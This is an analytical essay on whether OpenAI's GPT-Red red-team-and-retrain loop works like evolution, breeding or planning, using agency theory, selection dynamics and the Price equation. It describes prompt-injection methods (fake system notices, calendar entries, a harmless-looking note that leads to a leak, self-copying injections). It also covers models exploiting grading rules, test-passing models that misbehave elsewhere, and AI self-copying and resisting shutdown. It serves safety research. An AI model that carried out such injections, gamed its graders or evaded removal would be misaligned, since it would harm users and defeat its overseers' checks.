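Removing the later gain changes what an action leads to, so we can test whether the behaviour changes too. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability and otherwise on the left, and the floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If it heads left, the probability is 30%. The mouse counts as an agent because it would head left if the cheese were usually there and it could find this out. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a plug would,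 but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

A further experiment shows what the mouse is after. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Kenton and colleagues turned such experiments into a procedure for finding the decisions and goals in a system. They proved that it gives the right answer under five assumptions:

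- Separate agents have separate goals, and each agent's decisions affect its own goal directly or through a chain of ordinary causes.
- Every agent responds optimally to every change.
- When two choices are equally good, an agent always breaks the tie in the same way.
- Only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects.
- Experimenters can alter every link in the system at will, in a way the agents can detect.

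The first assumption excludes cases that matter for a training loop. When a person and a robot share one goal, the procedure identifies only one agent. When an agent can affect its own goal only by causing another agent to adapt, the procedure does not classify its choice as a decision. A defender that chose its behaviour to influence what the attacker learns would be such a case. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes, because omitting the real goal makes its immediate causes look like goals.

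Whether blind selection can meet the definition depends on how the mouse finds out about the change. In the formal version, experimenters apply the change to every repetition of the task, let the mouse learn from many trials, and measure its behaviour once the learning has settled, so adaptation through repeated trials counts.

On Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would not adapt, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Likewise, the process of reinforcement learning is an agent, but the trained policy, with its weights frozen, generally is not, because it would behave differently only after retraining in a different environment.

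So a blind training process can pass, and so can the worn-lock machine, because a different lock leads it to a different key. The definition separates adaptation from accidental fit, such as the rock's, but not foresight from trial and error. To separate those, a tester has to add the condition from the advance-notice test. The system may learn that its actions now have different effects, but it gets no trials under the new conditions before the tester records what it does.

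### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a yes-or-no answer, while *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score. The score is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

The calculation starts from a possible goal. For each level of success at that goal, one works out the most random behaviour that would reach that level, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. One then takes whichever of these predictions fits the system best and compares it with guessing at random:

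score = average log-probability of the actual choices under the best goal-based prediction − the same average under random guessing

For a mouse that can see the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time, the best prediction gives 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

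The same calculation applies to attacks of types A and B, with success as the goal. After three rounds of blind selection, 88% of the attacks are of type B and the pool scores 0.32, more than the first mouse scored. After five rounds it scores 0.64. A planner that chose the same mixtures of attacks would get the same scores, so the calculation measures how well a goal fits the behaviour, not what produced that behaviour.

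The original pool scores 0.37 even though 90% of its attacks are of the worse type, because reliably doing the opposite of what a goal requires counts as much as achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a minus sign.

They tried the measure on a simulated agent crossing a small grid beside a cliff. The score fell as the agent's moves became more random. It also fell when they enlarged the area that counted as the goal, because more behaviours would then do well by accident. But when they used a neural network to find the goal that best explained the agent's moves, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the area, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better.

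The result depends heavily on which outcome testers choose. Almost any fixed behaviour looks perfectly goal-directed if the supposed goal is to behave that way. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would therefore reveal little. A better outcome to measure for the defender is whether a secret leaves the system. If testers leave out the outcome a system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. Testers also need to run alternative behaviours in the same environment, which only OpenAI can do with GPT-Red.

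One of their theorems limits how far ahead a tester must look. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through certain nearer ones, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the nearer ones as towards the distant one.

### Does competence require a world model?

A planner needs a world model, so proof that a part of the loop must contain one would be evidence for planning. Conant and Ashby claimed such a result for regulators (systems that hold something steady against disturbances) and suggested that the result applies to the brain.

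Conant and Ashby measured a regulator's success by the entropy of its outcomes, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. Suppose the best possible regulator sometimes responded to the same state of the system in two ways that led to different outcomes. Shifting probability from one response to the other would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower the entropy, so the regulator could not have been the best. All its responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one response for each state gives a rule that assigns responses to states, which Conant and Ashby called a model.

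The main objection is that the proof does not establish what the title claims, because it covers only the simplest of the best regulators. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that others may do equally well while being needlessly complicated, and Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem shows only that some good regulators are models. "Model" also has a very weak meaning here. The rule may assign the same response to every state, so a valve that is always open would count as a model wherever leaving it open is best.

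Virgo and colleagues offer a repaired theorem that covers every good regulator. An observer can always interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings, and these beliefs change consistently as new information arrives. But the observer partly supplies the beliefs, and they may be trivial, so a thermostat satisfies the theorem as easily as a planner does.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a stronger result, showing how to extract predictions from an agent by offering it choices. To learn how often pressing a lever opens a door, a tester gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: the door opens at most 30 times in 100 presses, or it opens more than 30 times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them, and a competent agent picks the more likely one. The tester then repeats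 the offer with other numbers in place of 30. The number at which the agent's choice switches is close to the number of openings to expect in 100 presses.

The theorem states how accurate these estimates must be. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, then

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of successive steps in the goals the agent can handle. The failure rate δ is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible chance of success. For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.24 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and at most 0.075 if it can handle 101.

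The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that every state is reachable from every other, that the effects of actions never change, and that the agent sees the whole state. It also assumes that the agent chooses without randomness and can pursue many goals on request. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the environment fairly accurately even from agents that failed some of the goals completely.

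*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. If the agent chooses partly at random, the failure rate must be below one-half. The environment must still be finite and unchanging, with every state reachable from every other.

Richens and colleagues state that the theorem does not show what the agent uses the model for. The predictions can be recovered from the agent's choices, but the agent may never use them to compare options. People also use the term *world model* loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds it applied to video generators and learned simulators as well as to models of how an environment changes. Richens and colleagues use it to mean any sufficiently accurate set of transition probabilities.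 To be a planner, an agent must also use such predictions to choose its actions.

The theorem also doesn't cover systems that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can learn anything about the environment's probabilities from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, because it can take whichever action is best now.

These conditions fit a red-team-and-retrain loop poorly. Retraining changes the defender, so the same attack has different effects from one round to the next. The defender stays fixed during an attempt, but the attacker cannot take back a submitted attack, so it cannot return to some earlier states. GPT-Red is otherwise fairly similar to the agents in the theorem, because it receives many different goals and pursues them over several steps. Its competence therefore makes it plausible, but does not prove, that it has an internal model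 of defenders.

### Applying the tests to GPT-Red's loop

In the table, "evidence" means an observation of what a part did, and "design" means an inference from how OpenAI built it.

| Part | Advance notice | Delayed gain | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker during one attempt | Untested | Passes within the attempt | Probably a planner | Evidence, which learned routines might also explain |
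| Training update | Fails, because a notice has no way in | Fails from one round to the next | Blind selection, or very close to it | Design |
| Defender doing the user's task | Untested | Likely to pass on long tasks | Probably a planner | Mostly design |
| Defender resisting an attack | Untested | Untested | Open; a fixed rule could be enough | No direct evidence |
| Program that draws the next task | Fails | Fails | Not a planner | Design |
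| OpenAI's staff | Pass | Pass | Planners | Evidence from their published decisions |

#### The attacker during one attempt

The attacker has a represented goal, since OpenAI gives it one in words and a different goal leads to a different attack. Prediction is harder to establish. The attacker does better when it can revise its attacks in sequence, which shows that it uses feedback, but the worn-lock machine also uses feedback, so this doesn't show that the attacker predicts.

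The search for the four-digit number is better evidence. Until near the end, asking which group contains the number cannot reveal it, so each question is useful only for the later questions it makes possible. Halving the 10,000 possibilities each time always finds the number within 14 questions. GPT-Red may have been following a routine rather than planning, because halving is a well-known way to search and training rewards successful attempts. But it still had to recognise that the routine suited this defender and turn each step into a query, so planning is the more likely explanation.

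Wallace and colleagues had GPT-5.5, GPT-Red's starting point, write a single attack for each scenario without access to the defender. These attacks succeeded about as often as those of human red-teamers. Selection within the attempt cannot explain this, because GPT-5.5 wrote only one attack per scenario. It either predicted what would work or drew on patterns from its earlier training, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

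The results from the nine frozen defenders also can't show whether GPT-Red plans. Its attacks differed between defenders, which meets Kenton and colleagues' definition, but it had both trained against those defenders and queried them. Wallace and colleagues also found that high-level guidance readily steers GPT-Red's attacks. This is close to an advance-notice test, but the guidance specifies which strategy to use, so GPT-Red doesn't have to predict which one would work.

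A proper test would be easy to run. Testers could tell GPT-Red that a defender now ignores fake system notices but trusts calendar entries, then collect its first drafts without letting it query the defender. Some of these descriptions should be false. An attacker that predicts from what it has read would then consistently choose the wrong attack, whereas one that relies on old patterns would write much the same attacks whatever it was told.

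#### The training update

The update uses only what the models did and the reward they earned, so it can't use a message saying that next week's defender will be different. The developers could change the training in response to such a message, but the foresight would then come from them rather than from the update.

The update estimates how a small change in the weights would alter the reward. Some forms of reinforcement learning also train a critic, a component that predicts how much reward each action will bring. Both are predictions about tasks like those just attempted, and neither represents a defender that does not exist yet or compares possible futures of the loop.

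The result of the delayed-gain test depends on whether the gain comes within the same attempt or in a later round. Because the attacker earns its reward at the end of an attempt, the update can strengthen an early query that scores nothing by itself. But a behaviour that lowers the reward in this round becomes rarer, even if it would raise the reward three rounds later. The update can therefore produce an attacker that works toward a delayed reward within an attempt, even though the update itself does not favour gains in later rounds.

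The attacker's success dips and recovers during self-play, which fits this account, much as a cow's blood must cool before the centre in its brain reacts. This is only weak support, because a planner facing a stronger defender might also do worse for a time, so the verdict depends on the loop's design.

When Kenton and colleagues call such a training process an agent, they mean only that it adapts, not that it looks ahead.

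#### The defender

The defender has two jobs, and the tests may give different results for each. Fixing software or researching a question on the web requires steps that are useful only because of later ones, so doing either well suggests planning. The definition in *Discovering Agents* generally excludes a model with frozen weights, but a language model can read about a change. If it reads in its instructions that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it may avoid the command the first time it would otherwise have used it. A defender that did this with an unfamiliar command would pass the advance-notice test without retraining.

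A defender may not need to predict anything to resist an attack. OpenAI trains its models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source, so that a developer's outrank a user's and text from a web page has no authority. A defender could apply that ranking without predicting what would happen if it followed an injected instruction. GPT-5.6 resisted attacks in areas left out of its training, which shows that it learned something more general than a list of known attacks, but following a general rule doesn't require planning.

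An injection whose steps all look harmless could help distinguish a defender that predicts consequences from one that recognises suspicious wording. Suppose a web page asks the agent to save a note, and a later step of the user's own task will send every saved note to a stranger. The first defender could notice the leak before it happened, while the second would probably save the note. The tester would also need a version in which the notes stay private, because a defender that refuses both requests may only be applying a rule against obeying web pages. None of these tests shows whether a defender predicts how training will treat its answers.

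#### The people and software that choose the next round

Judging by their decisions, OpenAI's staff pass both tests. They kept the stronger half of one set of attacks out of GPT-5.6's training, giving up useful practice for a better measurement later. They also added ordinary tasks to GPT-Red's training so that it would stay honest and good at following instructions. They made self-copying injections a training goal when their only examples came from simulations, much as the cow reacts to cold air before its blood has cooled.

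Not every decision shows such foresight. The staff introduced a varied group of defenders only after early runs with a single defender gave disappointing results. They were responding to an error, although they presumably made some prediction about what effect variety would have.

The software that assembles each round does much less, since it draws a task and a goal without forecasting what the models will learn. A developer could replace the draw with a program that estimates which tasks would teach the defender most and chooses those, much as the search algorithms that Demski describes plan their next trial. That program would be a planner if it represented the defender's future robustness as its goal and compared tasks by their predicted effect on that robustness, even with the training update unchanged.

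## Deciding whether the whole loop is closer to evolution, breeding or planning

In GPT-Red's loop, the attacker probably plans within an attempt and OpenAI's staff plan from one model to the next, but the training update that connects the rounds does not look ahead. Dog breeding is a similar mixture, because the breeder has a purpose but inheritance produces puppies without regard to it. Breeding is therefore a third possibility for the loop as a whole, alongside blind selection and planning.

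### Darwin's three kinds of selection

Charles Darwin discussed breeding early in *On the Origin of Species* to prepare readers for the idea of natural selection. As the philosophers Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?*, he moved from one to the other by way of an intermediate case:

- Methodical selection: a breeder has a particular result in mind, such as a pigeon with a fuller tail, and breeds from the birds that come closest to it.
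- Unconscious selection: people breed from the animals they like best, and the breed changes in ways that none of them aimed at.
- Natural selection: nobody chooses. Individuals with some traits leave more offspring than others, so those traits spread.

Selection is "unconscious" when breeders choose animals deliberately but don't intend to change the breed. The owner of a pack of hunting dogs knows which dogs hunt best and breeds from them to have a good pack next year. After a century of such choices, the dogs may have longer legs and a different bark, although no owner intended to alter the breed.

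Both kinds of breeding, methodical and unconscious, occur in GPT-Red's loop. Selection for resistance to prompt injection is methodical, since OpenAI's staff chose that result, designed the scoring around it and tested for it. Selection for some other traits was unconscious. For example, GPT-Red tends to make more trial queries than GPT-5.5, the model it started from, although the scoring rewards successful attacks, not queries. Some of these traits are unwelcome, such as the habit of exploiting ambiguous grading rules.

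### How Darwinian the loop is

Breeding meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection just as life in the wild does, because the conditions don't depend on whether someone chooses which organisms reproduce. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2009 that processes that meet these conditions can still be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Boudry and Friederich use his account to compare AI development with evolution in nature.

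In a clear case of Darwinian evolution, variation is plentiful and copying is accurate but imperfect. Small changes to an individual usually make small differences to its success, which depends more on its own traits than on luck. Empires are a marginal case because they compete and grow but have no clear offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal because their copies don't vary, so selection has nothing new to act on.

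Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension for AI is how far intelligence directs the process. It can direct which variants arise, which ones continue, or both, and they think directing which ones continue matters more. Plant breeders, for example, sometimes use radiation to cause mutations in a crop. These mutations are as blind as natural ones, but the crop still changes in the direction the breeders choose.

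| Dimension | A clear case in nature | GPT-Red's loop |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | The attacker writes attacks with a goal in view; chance also affects what each model produces |
| Fidelity of copying | In animal and plant cells, generally at most about one error per ten billion base pairs each time a cell copies its DNA | Copies of the weights are practically exact; differences come from training |
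| Size of steps | Mostly small | Small in each training update, potentially large from one public model to the next |
| Lines of descent | From parents to offspring | Tangled, because attackers and public models shape one another |
| Choice of what continues | Nobody directs it | Staff set the goals and scoring, and decide which models to release |

The self-play loop is the most Darwinian of the three because it takes many small steps, each depending on what has just succeeded, though the attacker's variation is far from random. The release loop is much less Darwinian because engineers can redesign a model or its training between versions, which doesn't happen to animals between generations.

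The lines of descent also differ from those of most animals. GPT-Red took its starting weights from one public model, and its attacks helped train the next public model. Boudry and Friederich argue that this kind of borrowing between lines weakens the comparison with natural selection. But bacteria also exchange genes, so borrowing alone would not make a process unnatural. A stronger reason to compare the loop to breeding rather than natural selection is that staff control what continues.

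### A gradient step and a random mutation

The training update is the part of the loop most like mutation and selection. Developers usually train networks by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, a score that training is meant to lower. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Reinforcement learning can use the same method by treating a higher reward as a lower loss.

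Suppose a network has a single weight x and its loss is x². The slope of the loss is 2x, so at x = 3 it is 6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update is

new x = 3 − 0.1 × 6 = 2.4

and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76 in one step.

Mutation and selection would instead add a random number to x and keep the change only if the loss did not rise. About half of small mutations would raise the loss and be discarded. If the mutations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, each try moves x by about 0.004 on average, so getting from 3 to 2.4 takes about 150 tries. Larger mutations would be quicker here, but they work badly in a big network. When a mutation changes a million weights at random, only about a thousandth of its length typically lies along the direction of steepest improvement.

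The two methods are nevertheless closely related. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that mutation and selection can follow the same average path as gradient descent. The proof concerns a single network that mutates repeatedly, with no population. Each mutation changes every weight by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The match becomes exact only as the size of the mutations approaches zero. A single run follows gradient descent with random noise added, and the noise averages out only over many independent runs from the same starting point.

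The rule for accepting mutations determines which version of gradient descent results. If the process accepts only mutations that do not raise the loss, the average path follows the slope, but the steps are equally long on steep and gentle ground. If it also accepts some harmful mutations, with a probability that falls as the harm grows, the average path is that of ordinary gradient descent:

equivalent learning rate = β × σ² ÷ 2

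Here σ is the standard deviation of the mutations and β is how strictly the process rejects harmful ones.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on networks learning to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with 7,489 weights and biases, the average of 100 mutation runs was essentially the network that gradient descent produced. With the more lenient rule, individual runs on a smaller network looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs matched it. The two no longer match when mutations are too large, and the proof does not cover populations that exchange parts or mutations that change a network's layout.

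The proof also treats the loss as a fixed function of the weights. In self-play, the same attack becomes less successful as the defender improves, so the result applies at best to periods when the opponent hardly changes. It still helps classify the update, because it shows that following a slope requires no more foresight than keeping lucky mutations, though it is more efficient.

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler (2026) emphasises that gain. He writes that an organism that fails to reproduce contributes nothing to later generations, whereas gradient descent gathers information even from useless intermediate versions of a network. He considers this a fundamental difference from variation and selection. Whitelam and colleagues' result suggests that the difference is fundamental to the speed of learning but not always to its outcome.

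Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, finds that natural selection and gradient descent are also alike in giving credit to each part as if the others stayed fixed. Natural selection changes how common each gene is according to its average effect on reproduction, and gradient descent changes each weight according to its separate effect on the loss. Interactions between parts can make that credit misleading, although Frank notes that the method usually works well enough.

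The slope does give a rough forecast of how much an update will lower the loss. At x = 3, with a learning rate of 0.1, the forecast drop is 0.1 × 6² = 3.6, close to the actual drop of 3.24. But the forecast is reliable only for small steps. With a learning rate of 1.1, the forecast drop is 39.6, which is impossible because the loss is only 9. The update would actually move x to −3.6, where the loss is 12.96. A planner that compared the points where the two updates land would reject −3.6. Plain gradient descent makes the move anyway, because it uses only the slope at the current point and doesn't check the loss at the next one.

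### Whether selection favours selfish models

If the loop resembles evolution in the wild, its products might acquire the traits that such evolution tends to favour. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) makes a similar argument about AI development in general. He argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because competition between companies and between countries weakens safety measures, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

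Selfishness in this sense means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. It doesn't require intention. For example, the lancet liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat the ant and become the parasite's next host.

Hendrycks gives an example of how competition could favour such behaviour in AI. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks points out that the copies need not be exact, because heredity requires only some similarity between successive versions, which developers provide when they reuse designs, data and training environments. The release loop meets that condition even when a new public model does not start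 from the old one's weights.

#### The reply from domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His first premise is plausible in the broad sense, which includes breeding, but his second is true only of blind selection. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions, yet most breeds are docile because people don't breed from dogs that attack them. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and they regard current AI systems as domesticated in that sense.

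They add that domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to be aggressive, and an army could do the same with AI weapons. The argument therefore removes a general reason to expect selfishness, but how the AI behaves still depends on the breeders' aims and skill.

That exposes the domestication argument to another objection, which is that the breeders compete. A company that spends longer on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition in aviation coexisted with large improvements in safety, because passengers care about crashes and regulators set standards. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. But this kind of pressure works best when customers notice failures, as they do with plane crashes. The user of a browser agent may never learn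 that a hidden instruction made it leak a password.

#### How much control breeders have

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction, according to the abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. The three researchers are less reassured by domestication than Boudry is.

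In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes one of their objections, that a cow that gives more milk is no harder to control, but developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which may make a system harder to control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The example shows that a system can gain skill without gaining a wish to escape. It is weaker evidence about a system like GPT-Red, which writes and runs its own programs, because a chess program can only choose moves.

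In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders of complex AI systems will inevitably judge them by outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the failure.

Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders selected dogs by outward traits for thousands of years without understanding their genes. This is a good reason to keep calling the process breeding, but it does not make the process safe. Boudry and Friederich mention that breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by reactivating a dormant gene. GPT-Red's loop has the same limitation as breeding, because OpenAI's automatic graders also score what models do.

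Breeding also has to work with inherited traits. Boudry (2025) notes in *The Selfish Machine* that dogs still bite and cattle still resist slaughter, because domestication has not erased the instincts of their wild ancestors. Language models have no such ancestors, but they learn from human writing, which is full of people deceiving others and trying to stay alive. Drexler calls this the "mimicry channel". He expects the resulting behaviour to depend on context and to be easier to change than an animal's basic drives.

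#### When nobody controls reproduction

Domesticated animals become feral when they escape and choose their own mates, and AI systems could do something similar if they copied themselves without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich concede that Hendrycks would then be right to worry, because superintelligent systems that competed for computing power over many generations could come to resist being switched off.

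Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably become feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, not the end of the world. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to remove such systems would favour those best at evading removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In their reply, they also cite work in which some AI systems copied themselves without being told to and others copied themselves by breaking into computers. They do not attribute either result to evolution, but argue that the ability to self-copy makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

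The self-copying injections that OpenAI found come closest to this case within GPT-Red's loop. If they spread among agents outside the company, they would evolve by natural selection, while the defenders would still be bred, because OpenAI would still control which models it trained.

#### Selection for usefulness

*The Resource Frame* questions whether AI development selects for survival. Every animal's ancestors all lived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation is basic to how animals work. Developers instead keep weights, designs and training methods that perform well on tasks, and they don't score a system's own persistence. Drexler therefore likens AI to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, often leaving them less able to live in the wild.

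He also argues that a reward in reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, but the model does not collect rewards over its lifetime as a person collects wages. Training a system to win a game need not make it want to play. He accepts that reinforcement learning and imitating human behaviour can still produce goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour under certain conditions.

Drexler thinks the main danger is selection that works as intended. Social media companies selected recommendation systems that held people's attention. The systems became good at it, and the results included addiction and polarisation. AI systems that are very good at giving people what they seem to want could similarly weaken human judgement without having any goals of their own. A red-team-and-retrain loop has the same problem on a small scale if a defender can score well with a grader without being secure.

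Drexler says he needs to show only that some ways of building capable AI avoid dangerous agency, whereas his opponents must show that none do. This is a fair answer to the claim that all advanced AI will seek power. But someone assessing a particular loop needs to know whether that loop avoids dangerous agency, and can't infer this from the existence of safe designs elsewhere.

### Whether a whole made of planners is a planner

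GPT-Red's loop contains planners, but that alone does not make the loop a planner. Buyers and sellers in a market also plan, yet Boudry and Friederich note that competition among them can produce outcomes that none of them intended.

Suppose ten fishing boats share a bay, and each can catch 10 tonnes this year. Every tonne left in the water becomes 3 tonnes next year, when the boats will divide the extra fish equally. A captain who stays in port gives up 10 tonnes this year and gets only 3 next year, a tenth of the 30 tonnes those fish become. So every captain goes fishing. If they had all stayed in port, each would have given up 10 tonnes and received 30. All ten captains can foresee this and plan correctly for themselves, and the fleet still gets the worse result.

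A single owner of all ten boats would keep them in port, giving up 100 tonnes to get 300. The boats, the fish and the forecasts are the same as before, but someone now compares results for the whole fleet and controls what each boat does.

A market can pass the advance-notice test without being a planner. When forecasters predict frost in a coffee-growing region, traders may push up the price of coffee before any plant has died. But the market as a whole has no represented goal for the price or the harvest.

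A research community is another mixed case. Each laboratory may plan its experiments carefully, and the field may progress quickly, without anyone comparing possible futures for the field and assigning work accordingly. A funding body that did this, and could enforce its choices, would bring the field closer to planning.

Conversely, a whole can plan even if its parts do not. A chess program plans, although no single instruction in it compares moves and their consequences. An organisation can also plan without being one unified mind. Drexler describes organisations in which some teams draw up options, others choose among them or carry them out, and monitors report the results, so no one person does all the planning. The lack of a single agent in charge of a training loop is therefore only weak evidence that the loop doesn't plan.

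In GPT-Red's loop, the attacker's plans cover its current attack, and the defender's cover the user's task. Together, they don't form a plan for the next ten rounds. OpenAI's staff do have aims for later models and can control the rounds, so the loop and its staff together are a planner in the way that a kennel and its breeder are. But breeding describes the process better than planning does, because the staff specify only some of the result. They ask for models that resist attacks, and training finds the weights and most of the strategies.

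### What each verdict would require

Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators will struggle to use the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model as well as the model itself. For a training loop, the conditions could be as follows.

| Verdict | What would have to be true | What an investigator could look for |
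|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Variants continue because they spread or survive, and nobody with a purpose controls which ones do | Copies that appear without approval and keep spreading after developers change the scoring |
| Breeding | People with a purpose control what continues, but trial and training produce most of the traits | Later models that change when developers change the goals, along with traits that nobody requested |
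| Planning | Something in the loop represents a result in later rounds, predicts how its options would affect that result, and controls the present round accordingly | Preparation for an announced change, or a sacrifice for a later round, without staff deciding on it |

GPT-Red's loop meets the conditions for breeding. OpenAI's staff control the goals, the scoring and the releases. Adding self-copying to the goals produced self-copying injections. Training has also produced traits that nobody requested, such as the larger number of trial queries.

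Automation alone would not change the verdict. Boudry applies the same standard to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose coding agents rewrite their own code. He counts it as breeding because people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents produce new versions.

If the loop is closer to breeding, it also matters how closely the staff watch the models. Staff who examine how a model behaves can select against a trait they dislike. If they approve each model on its overall score alone, more of its traits will come from unconscious selection, even though the staff can still stop the loop.

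## Estimating which traits the loop favours

Blind selection keeps any model that passes its tests, and a model can pass without being safe. A browser agent might resist every malicious email yet obey instructions hidden in calendar entries. If the tests use only emails, the training update does nothing to correct that fault, and staff who approve each model on its overall score won't notice it. The fault may even spread if the models that have it also tend to score well. An equation from evolutionary biology shows how fast that can happen.

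### The Price equation

George Price published the equation in 1970, after a career that had included the Manhattan Project and computer development at IBM. It divides the change in a trait's average into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w Δz) ÷ w̄

Each candidate has an amount z of the trait and a fitness w, which here is its chance of passing. The averages of z and w over all candidates are z̄ and w̄. Δz is the change in z from a candidate to the version of it that enters the next round. E stands for an average, and Cov for the covariance, which is the average of w × z minus w̄ × z̄. The covariance is positive if candidates with more of the trait tend to pass more often.

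Gardner explains in *Price's equation made clear* (2020) that the equation follows from definitions alone. Each candidate contributes to the next round in proportion to its fitness, so the new average is E(w × (z + Δz)) ÷ w̄. Subtracting the old average and grouping the parts that contain Δz gives the equation's two terms.

Gardner calls the first term selection and the second transmission. If a developer only chose among finished models, selection would account for all of the change in the trait's average, because no individual model would change. If the developer retrained every model and kept them all in equal numbers, only transmission would remain. Gardner also shows that the selection term equals the slope of fitness against the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance. Selection therefore can't change a trait that every candidate has to the same degree, however much the trait matters.

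The equation follows from definitions, so it predicts nothing by itself. Gardner reports that critics likened it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. He answers that a child learning football needs to know exactly that, and that the equation is useful in the same way because it defines selection. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, which applies the equation to changes in songs, adds that the covariance may differ in the next generation. Projecting a trait forward therefore requires an assumption about future pass rates.

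### From one candidate in a hundred to half

Suppose a loop has 100 candidates. One always passes the tests but misbehaves outside them. The other 99 behave well everywhere, but the tests wrongly fail each of them 10% of the time. Each candidate's share of the next round is proportional to its pass rate, and for now the candidates themselves don't change.

Let z be 1 for a misbehaving candidate and 0 for the others, so that z̄ is the misbehaving share. At the start, the average fitness is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.901, and the covariance is 0.01 − 0.901 × 0.01 = 0.00099. The first round's change is therefore

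Δz̄ = 0.00099 ÷ 0.901 = 0.0011

and the share rises from 1% to 1.11%. Hardly anyone would notice that. But the ratio of misbehaving to well-behaved candidates grows by the same factor every round:

ratio after n rounds = (1 ÷ 99) × (1 ÷ 0.9)ⁿ

The share of candidates that misbehave is 2.8% after 10 rounds, 7.7% after 20, 19% after 30 and about 51% after 44. Growth is fastest around round 44, at 2.6 percentage points a round, because the variance is greatest when about half the candidates have the trait.

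The average pass rate has meanwhile risen from 90% to 95%, so anyone watching only the scores would see steady improvement. The misbehaving candidate gained because the test's errors lowered only the other candidates' scores, not because the test rewarded misbehaviour.

A held-out test can reveal the difference if it covers situations that the ordinary tests leave out. Suppose the developer runs one after round 44. The misbehaving candidates fail it half the time, the others again fail it 10% of the time, and the developer drops whatever fails. The ratio shrinks to 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or 56%, of what it was, and the misbehaving share falls from 51% to 37%. Ordinary selection then makes up the lost ground in

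ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.9) = 5.6 rounds

A screen of this kind every five rounds would therefore hold the trait down, while one every six rounds would only slow it.

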